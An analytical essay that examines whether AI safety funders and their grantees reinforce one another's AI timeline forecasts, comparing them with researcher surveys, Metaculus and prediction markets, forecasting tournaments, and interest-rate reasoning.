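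The growth in spending is harder to attribute to timelines. In the March 2026 letter where he explained his shorter timelines, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it then roughly tripled. He had also written that Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Oehlsen's second reason for urgency was that organisations should grow now so they can use money from new donors later. The foundation was also expanding its grants for global health and farm animals, which short AI timelines do not obviously explain. Oehlsen thought most of the AI work was worth doing "even under long timelines".

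However, a funder that follows the leverage argument backs preparation for early AI whatever its own median timeline, so it will mostly fund people who expect early AI. If it later forgets why it chose them, their agreement will look like evidence that AI will arrive early.

### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

Funders have tried to protect themselves by inviting criticism. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of its reports and ran an essay contest that grew out of a more ambitious one at the Future Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

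Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former housemate, was by then at the Future Fund. In September 2022 he published his probabilities and offered prizes for changing them. He put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. An analysis that moved him to 10% or 45% would win $500,000, and one that moved him below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. He offered similar prizes for changing his estimate that, if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe.

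The thresholds slightly favoured sceptics, who needed weaker evidence to reach theirs. Lowering the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against it, while raising it from 20% to 45% takes about 3.3 in favour. Beckstead thought AGI by 2100 was 60% likely, and the only prize for changing that estimate was for lowering it.

The contest's best feature was a panel of superforecasters, chosen by an outside company, who could award prizes that the Future Fund had refused. Beckstead acknowledged that contestants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. FTX went bankrupt within weeks, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

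Beckstead's announcement also shows how one funder's timeline can depend on another's. In explaining his 20%, he said he was "heavily citing" Open Philanthropy's reports because he thought they were excellent and knew them well. He used Davidson's work for his starting probabilities and cited Cotra's on how much computing power AGI might need. An applicant who saw both funders give AGI a substantial chance within 20 years would have been seeing largely the same opinion twice.

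Open Philanthropy launched its smaller contest in March 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were its own employees, whose estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that contestants could not tailor essays to any one judge's beliefs. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, in either direction.

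The foundation considered using outside judges this time but decided against it because they could not say what would change its own staff's minds. That makes sense if the purpose is to inform the staff. But judges who reward what persuades them can't reward a correct argument that they wrongly reject, whereas the superforecasters in the earlier contest could have rewarded it.

Schukraft reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for rejecting an argument from evolution that AI's abilities would suddenly outpace its good behaviour. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that AI is less than 1% likely to deceive its trainers by default,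 and Zach Freitas-Groff won another for using historical comparisons to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, who examined how uncertainty affects estimates of AI risk. Open Philanthropy separately gave FRI $75,000 for a forecasting tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI.

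Yudkowsky accused the foundation of predictably giving all the money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He was broadly right that the winners leaned that way, and the foundation accepted that they were more sceptical than its staff. But only one of the six winning essays was mainly about timing, so we can learn little from the contest about how the judges treated arguments about timing.

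It also doesn't follow that the judges were biased. Open Philanthropy already took AI more seriously than most people did, so most people who disagreed with it would have been sceptics. Schukraft did not report how many of the 135 entries argued for earlier dates or greater danger, or how good those entries were, so we can't separate bias from a lopsided pool of entries. The judges also disliked some of the conclusions they rewarded, and gave a few prizes partly for clear argument.

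The foundation paid $300,000 in prizes, mostly to people who thought it too worried. This is reassuring about the suspected loop, because a foundation that wanted its urgency confirmed would not have done that. It doesn't mean the criticism had much effect, though. The foundation said the winning essays as a group had not changed its judges' views a great deal, and it did not publish the judges' before-and-after estimates.

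### Donors from AI companies

New donors could bring new timelines. Coefficient Giving's AI teams wrote in May that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Berger expected the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy. In 2025, the foundation had already directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes.

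If many of the new donors made their money at AI companies, they will probably share their colleagues' expectations, and their fortunes will depend on some of those expectations coming true. Advisers who want to keep such clients may find it awkward to tell them that AI is further off than they think. So far this is only a plausible worry, because neither Berger nor Oehlsen said what the new donors believe about timelines or described a donor changing the foundation's view.

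AI companies' expectations reach the field more directly through their staff. Oehlsen announced Project Tailwind, a programme to find and fund founders of ambitious AI safety organisations, and she thought many employees of the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Employees who accept funding will have formed their timelines before the foundation paid them, so they would not be repeating its forecasts back to it. However, founders from the same company may well have got their timelines from the same colleagues.

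## Surveys of AI researchers as an outside check

Most people who publish AI research neither work for AI safety funders nor receive money from them. If these researchers expect powerful AI at about the same time as funders and grantees do, feedback between funders and grantees can't be the only reason for those timelines. If the researchers also changed their forecasts when funders and grantees did, both groups may have been reacting to the same events.

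Some researchers gave similar dates before the largest funder published any. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Cotra's later median of about 2050 was therefore not unusual. But both authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which later received Open Philanthropy money, so the people running the survey were close to the researchers being funded.

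### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who heads the research project AI Impacts, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Karnofsky cited the 2016 round in his 2021 summary.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the first three rounds. In 2022 they invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and offered $50 for taking part. They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and others about "full automation of labor" (FAOL).

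| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 the researchers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI.

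Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' forecasts differ. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the obstacles easier to imagine.

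Smaller changes in wording mattered too. When Grace's team asked in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years, or 2040. When they instead named future years and asked for the probability by each, the answers implied 34 years, or 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines answers to both versions of the question. The team also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years.

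In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers. It pooled the HLMI and FAOL questions and estimated that the median respondent gave full automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. No one had answered questions about those two years directly, so the figures depend on curves fitted to each person's other answers, and the fitting may partly explain the extreme ones.

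The same survey can thus be accurately cited for "50% by 2047" by an applicant who wants to sound urgent, or for "20% by 2048" by a sceptic. Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates, because the wording of these questions stayed nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by about 35% for both HLMI (from 37 years to 24) and FAOL (from 142 years to 93).

### Who paid, who ran it and who answered

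Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey also has some personal ties to the funders. Its acknowledgments thank Ajeya Cotra, Alexander Berger, Nick Beckstead, Jaan Tallinn and Daniel Kokotajlo, among many others, without specifying what each contributed.

Neither connection gave the funders much control over the answers. Grace's team selected invitees from lists of published papers. They registered their 2023 analysis plan in advance and posted the questions and anonymised data, so anyone who distrusts how they combined the forecasts can try another method. The funders and organisers had more influence over which questions to ask and which result to put first. The HLMI date, which comes decades earlier, usually gets more attention.

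Respondents could still have absorbed the field's own forecasts. The best clue to how much they had is that only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Most had probably not read Cotra or Karnofsky closely. By October 2023, though, they had seen a year of news about ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI risk, so some of the safety field's urgency had reached them indirectly.

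The same 7.6% is also a reason to give the answers less weight. People who have barely considered a question are less likely to repeat a funder's answer, but also less likely to have a good one. The large wording effects are what we would expect if people were forming their opinions during the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes.

The survey can also influence a funder's forecast. Karnofsky had consulted the 2016 answers before settling on a date of about 2060, so the survey's date of 2061 is not fully independent confirmation of his forecast.

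### The people who did not reply

Invitations to the 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 85% of the recipients did not take part. A commenter on AI Impacts' EA Forum summary of the results argued that this made the survey a poor guide to what AI researchers think, because those unconcerned about AI might have ignored the invitation. The commenter said that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each.

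Grace replied that her team had tried offering $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people responded. The invitations had also described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so recipients had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on risk. Another commenter noted that some groups, such as academics, had been about one and a half times as likely to respond as others, and doubted that opinions about risk would affect response rates much more than that.

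The same reasoning applies to timelines. Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI before a certain date, and those people were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then the true share among all researchers is 40%. Correcting for this bias would move the typical date later, but a bias of this size wouldn't make a field of sceptics look worried.

Nonresponse could also have made the overall date later. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so fuller participation from Asia might have made the overall date slightly earlier. Most of the other traits had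 no clear relationship with people's dates.

A steady bias would affect the level of each forecast more than the change between rounds. The added venues don't explain the change either, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the full sample. ChatGPT may have changed who replied, but that effect would have to be large to produce a 13-year shift by itself.

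### Whether outsiders expected AI later

Researchers always expected AI much later than the funders did when the survey question used the "full automation of labor" (FAOL) wording, but the difference was small at first under the "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) wording.

| Year | AI researchers' median for HLMI | Medians of people in or near the funded field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
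| 2020–21 | – | Cotra about 2050, Karnofsky about 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 | Cotra 2040 |
| 2023 | 2047 | Kokotajlo 2027, Cotra 2036, Erdil 2063 |

These forecasts describe different events. Cotra's and Karnofsky's dates up to 2022 are for transformative AI, and the three from 2023 are for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. HLMI also covers physical tasks, so we expect it to come later than the remote-job milestone.

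When Cotra's draft and Karnofsky's summary appeared, their forecasts were not far from those of the surveyed researchers, and both gave lower probabilities for 2036 than the researchers had. The foundation's published probabilities for 2036 don't show that the feedback loop was already making it overconfident that AI would arrive early.

A clear gap had opened by 2022, when Cotra's median was 20 years earlier than the researchers'. In 2023 the gap was still about 11 years, partly because she was forecasting an easier event. The insiders also disagreed with each other, and Erdil gave a later date than the outside researchers did.

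### Whether outsiders moved at the same time

Cotra shortened her timeline before the surveyed researchers shortened theirs. Her median for transformative AI fell by ten years between 2020 and 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' HLMI date moved by only one year, and their FAOL date became 28 years later. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, their HLMI date became 13 years earlier and their FAOL date 48 years earlier.

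The timing suggests that both groups were responding to the same events only if researchers outside the funded field responded later. Perhaps Cotra and her colleagues noticed the importance of scaling up language models before most researchers did, because forecasting was their job. Or perhaps people in the funded field had been persuading one another, and later events happened to shift outsiders' views in the same direction. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right for the years before 2022. The 2023 shift is harder to attribute to funders' influence on their grantees, because most of the people whose views changed were not grantees.

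Outsiders may have shortened their timelines partly because insiders had become better at getting publicity. The forecasts for specific tasks give some reason to suspect this. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, the 50% date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. If researchers had mainly learned that AI was mastering particular skills sooner than expected, we might expect these dates to have changed more. But many of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left less room for the dates to move earlier.

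### What has changed since 2023

The 2047 date is now three years old, but people still use it as if it were current. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey and presents it alongside prediction markets and computing-based models that centre on the 2030s. Some of the difference is probably due to the passage of time, and some is due to differing definitions. The report's main definition of AGI requires AI to do most economically valuable work, while HLMI requires it to do every task.

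AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". In a smaller 2024 survey of AI researchers, cited in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), 63% expected AGI within 20 years, so the typical respondent put it no later than 2044.

Researchers outside the companies remained doubtful that current approaches would lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research, and about three-quarters thought that scaling up these approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result challenges forecasts like Cotra's, which rely heavily on growth in computing power, but it doesn't give a date for AGI. Someone could agree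 with the majority and still expect a new approach to succeed within ten years.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found a similar divide. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies, although almost everyone was willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion" as a natural result of automating AI research. Because the sample is small, the interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

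People in the AI safety community have meanwhile shortened their timelines considerably. Epoch AI reported that half the participants in a 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest expected HLMI by 2030, and described such views as common in that community. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond METR's estimate.

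Surveys from the same autumn show concern and large differences in expectations, but they don't give a matching date from outside researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, and someone can want AI to slow down without expecting it to transform the world soon.

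*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic itself published the survey, and neither group represents AI researchers who work elsewhere. More recent expert dates have to come from standing panels such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, whose members answered in April and May 2026.

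## Forecasting platforms and tournaments as an outside check

Most of the researchers in Grace's surveys had hardly thought about when advanced AI would arrive, and nobody rewarded them for being right. Forecasting platforms and tournaments use people who forecast often, and they score the forecasts when the outcome is known. They are a better outside check than a survey if their forecasters don't base their timelines on the funders' timelines.

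### How many opinions become one date

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the site scores each person's predictions, which encourages people to revise them. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus combines the distributions, giving more weight to recent ones, and people usually quote the median of the result. The median therefore mostly reflects people who keep updating their forecasts on AI questions.

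Prediction markets produce probabilities through trading. If a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%, and traders who disagree can move the price by betting against it. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Kalshi is a regulated exchange, and its World Cup odds appeared inside ChatGPT in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*).

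Real-money prediction markets give people a reason to be careful, but they work badly for distant events. At 5% interest, a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth about 31 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. A low price may therefore mean only that traders don't want to tie up their money.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts looked ahead by hours to years, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts of AGI made decades in advance.

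### What Metaculus forecasters are predicting

Two Metaculus questions supply most of the AGI dates that people quote. A user signing as Anthony (2020) opened the first in January 2020. It asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system, and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) sets out the terms. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
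- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

The second question, opened in August 2020, asks about a "general" AI system and sets harder conditions than the first. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as a machine and participants can exchange text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on MMLU, a wide-ranging knowledge test, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve on the first attempt 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.

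| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the latest Metaculus figures, the middle half of the crowd's probability for the arrival of general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people have forecast on that question.

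The biggest move towards earlier dates came before mid-2023. During 2025 the general-AI median moved later, from April 2030 to June 2033, although Cotra, the best-known forecaster in the funded field, had written around the start of that year that her timelines had become much shorter. The crowd was evidently not just copying her. Some of the change may have come from new participants, since the number of forecasters rose from about 1,500 to 1,800 over the same months.

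None of these dates is a forecast of transformative AI. On a separate Metaculus question about how fast the world economy will grow five years after AGI, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% a year, below the 20–30% that Cotra's definition requires. An applicant who cites Metaculus for "AGI by 2030" is citing the general-AI question, which is about when a system will assemble a model car and pass three other tests. According to a LessWrong post summarised by Longterm Wiki, a system could pass those benchmarks and still not act independently enough to replace human workers.

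Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second question and resolves on the same terms. In April 2026 it showed an expected date of 2036. An expected date is an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival pulls an average later than a median, so the later date doesn't mean that Manifold's traders were more sceptical. The market had only 23 traders, and all of them could look up the Metaculus number before betting.

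### A tournament designed to make people argue

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on various risks to humanity. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

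Rose Hadshar and the institute published the tournament's results on timelines. In one question, participants forecast the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on knowledge and programming tests, and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. In another, they forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI existed. After the tournament, the institute sent participants an unpaid survey with stricter definitions.

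| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median date for advanced AI, with 90% range | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% |
| A year of world growth above 15% by 2070 (survey) | 4% | 16% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 24 experts answered the tournament's timeline questions, and at most nine of those experts specialised in AI. The survey had more respondents. Its definition of AGI required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a similarly deep transformation. That helps explain why superforecasters gave AGI under this definition a 13% chance by 2070, but gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2100.

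The superforecasters disagreed strongly with the funder. In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2040. The superforecasters gave about a 4% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070, which is a lower bar than hers. They also disagreed with Metaculus, whose median for general AI was 2040 when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, even though the tournament's definition, unlike Metaculus's, didn't require the AI to assemble a model car.

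To see where the disagreement came from, Hadshar put the forecasters' answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model similar to Cotra's that uses trends in AI performance instead of biology to estimate the computation needed. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's default inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The growth rate of spending on the largest training run mattered most. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%.

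Even with the superforecasters' own inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, more than ten times the probability they gave when asked directly. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the model is about what AI can do and the survey question was about economic growth. The rest suggests that the superforecasters doubted the model's whole approach.

### What the forecasters read, and whether they changed their minds

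Each team in the tournament summarised its members' arguments, and some of the summaries cited the funder's forecasts as authority. One team gave the predictions of Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus as reasons for an earlier date, saying "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to them because they had thought hard about the question or had good records. On a different question, the same team listed Karnofsky's probabilities alongside the three forecasts he had based them on, which were the expert survey, the biological anchors and the semi-informative priors. It also cited Cotra's move to earlier dates and a recent 15-year drop in the Metaculus median. Counting each of these as a separate reason would have been double counting. In another team, members who expected training budgets to grow quickly were following Cotra.

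The funder's forecasts reached people outside its circle, and some of them treated the forecasts as evidence. Most superforecasters still gave dates far from the funder's. A summary of arguments doesn't show how much weight anyone gave them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that months of argument between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views, and that the specialists remained more worried, above all about AI. They suggested that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when a question won't resolve for a long time. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

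That finding concerns risk more than dates, but it bears on the suspected feedback loop. The participants saw many opposing opinions and kept their own, so there was no information cascade between the two groups. But if forecasters don't respond to one another's arguments, a funder can infer from their final disagreement only that someone is wrong, not who.

### A panel that answers every month

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. It is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. The forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from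 disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

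The experts put the probability of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, on the condition that it arrives by 2100. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the experts' two points gives a date of about 2057 or 2058, rather than 2050.

The question also asks panelists to predict what the panel will believe. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that an earlier question of this kind had asked panelists to predict one another's later judgements, but the write-up treated the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. A panelist can expect 30% of colleagues to call progress rapid without giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report.

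LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can show whether members changed their minds or the membership changed. In the first round and again nine months later, panel members rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started out more sceptical and moved about twice as far. Funders became more urgent over the same period, which fits the idea that both groups and the funders were reacting to the same events. The ninth round covered risks instead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), so the spring figures are the panel's latest on AGI.

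### How independent the forecasters are

All of this work has shared funding to some degree. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Forecasters competed for prizes on 111 questions about benchmarks, computing hardware, research papers and the economy. The foundation could soon check these outcomes, and none of the four categories was the arrival date of AGI. It recommended $6.3 million for FRI in December 2022, after the persuasion tournament had closed, and has since commissioned research from the institute to inform its grants.

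Overlap with the AI safety community is a bigger problem for the open platforms. Critics often suspect that effective altruists and members of the "rationalist" community around LessWrong, many of whom are worried about AI, are over-represented on Metaculus and Manifold. This is plausible, because forecasters on both sites choose their own questions. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to keep updating a forecast that may not resolve in their lifetime. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that makes grants. In late 2019, Metaculus ran a separate series of AI questions for a group that mixed its top forecasters with AI safety experts.

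The tournament had this problem too. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the EA Forum, invited readers to apply and asked about their views on existential risk. Recruiting this way probably affected the experts more than the superforecasters, who had qualified through their forecasting records on other subjects.

Choosing forecasters by their track records doesn't prevent self-selection if they can then decide whether to answer. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong records, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had earlier given about a 5% chance of advanced AI, as they defined it, by 2035. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts and the different definitions may explain some of the gap, but Samotsvety also noted that members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part.

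Forecasters shared some evidence because the weakly general AI question opened with findings from surveys of AI researchers, including a 2040 median for high-level machine intelligence. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) displays the crowd's quartiles beside the blanks where forecasters enter their own, so newcomers can hardly avoid seeing them. The tournament handled this better by collecting forecasts before any discussion. LEAP's panelists answer individually, but they can read the published results of earlier rounds.

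Copying of this kind limits how much accuracy a large crowd can add. If forecasters' errors correlate at 0.2, the average of even 1,900 forecasts is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones. Prieto found that questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate answers, which is consistent with this. But every question he studied had at least 25 forecasters, and adding people to a crowd that size may not help much even if they don't copy.

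### Disagreement that the funder paid for

The tournament is the best evidence that grantees need not agree with their funder. A funder whose own forecaster expected transformative AI by about 2040 supported an institute that published much later dates, then gave it another $75,000 for the work that produced them. Even if Yudkowsky was right that the foundation welcomed disagreement only when it favored later dates, such disagreement could not have confirmed the funder's urgency.

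FRI's chief executive has said that part of the AI grantmaking budget should pay for evidence that sharpens views on timelines, and that comparing the AI safety community with more typical experts helps show how far to trust each. He gave one example of an effect on grants. Tournament participants expected most existing benchmarks to be solved within a few years, and progress on them would not have settled the disagreements about AI's impact. This helped prompt the foundation to invite proposals for better benchmarks. He gave no public example of a grantmaker changing a timeline because of FRI's forecasts, and said that for confidentiality reasons FRI had mostly shared its case studies with funders, who judged their value. Outsiders therefore have to take FRI's and its funders' word for much of the benefit.

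The Metaculus median for AGI is now 2030, close to what the foundation's current and former leaders have been saying, while the panel's experts put it at least 20 years later. The people who chose to forecast AI expect it sooner than the people an institute recruited. This could be because selection makes the open platforms too confident, or because people who follow AI closely understand it better. The evidence so far favours the second explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than other participants in the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts did better.

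A funder therefore has a fair reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' late dates. Berger did something similar when he cited forecasters' underestimates as a reason to take fast progress seriously. The danger is that the panel's membership could also shift toward people who have been right lately. The institute's chief executive was surprised by how few of its experts expected transformative effects, and plans to recruit more forecasters who do. That would allow a fairer comparison of the two views, but it could also make the panel's median earlier without anyone changing their mind, so the original members' answers will be a better guide to whether opinions have changed.

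## What financial markets imply about AI timelines

Bond traders risk money, while people who forecast AGI on Metaculus or an expert panel risk little more than their reputations. Most bond traders also have no reason to know what Ajeya Cotra or any AI safety funder believes. When Cotra's forecasts were at their most influential, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, and Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is far too small to move a market of that size. Bond prices are therefore the outside check least exposed to the suspected feedback between funders and grantees.

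Someone has to infer a date for AI from bond prices, and the people who have tried are closer to the field than the traders are. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published the best-known attempt, an essay on the EA Forum, in January 2023. They used Cotra's probabilities as an input, and the essay later won one of the first prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest. The prize is a poor reason to distrust them, since they wrote the essay before the contest opened.

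### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) rise when people expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to make them much richer or to kill them. If they expect to be much richer, an extra dollar later will matter less to them than a dollar now, so they save less and borrow more. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save. Either way, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, which pushes the rate up.

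Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is time preference (how much people prefer having things sooner), and g is expected yearly growth. The curvature of utility, σ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If σ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ, but it is easier to follow as a separate yearly probability, m:

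r ≈ ρ + σg + m

With time preference of 1%, σ of 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Raising growth to 30% gives a real rate of 31%. Keeping growth at 2% but adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction gives a real rate of 8%. In the data that Chow and colleagues collected, real rates had never exceeded 5%.

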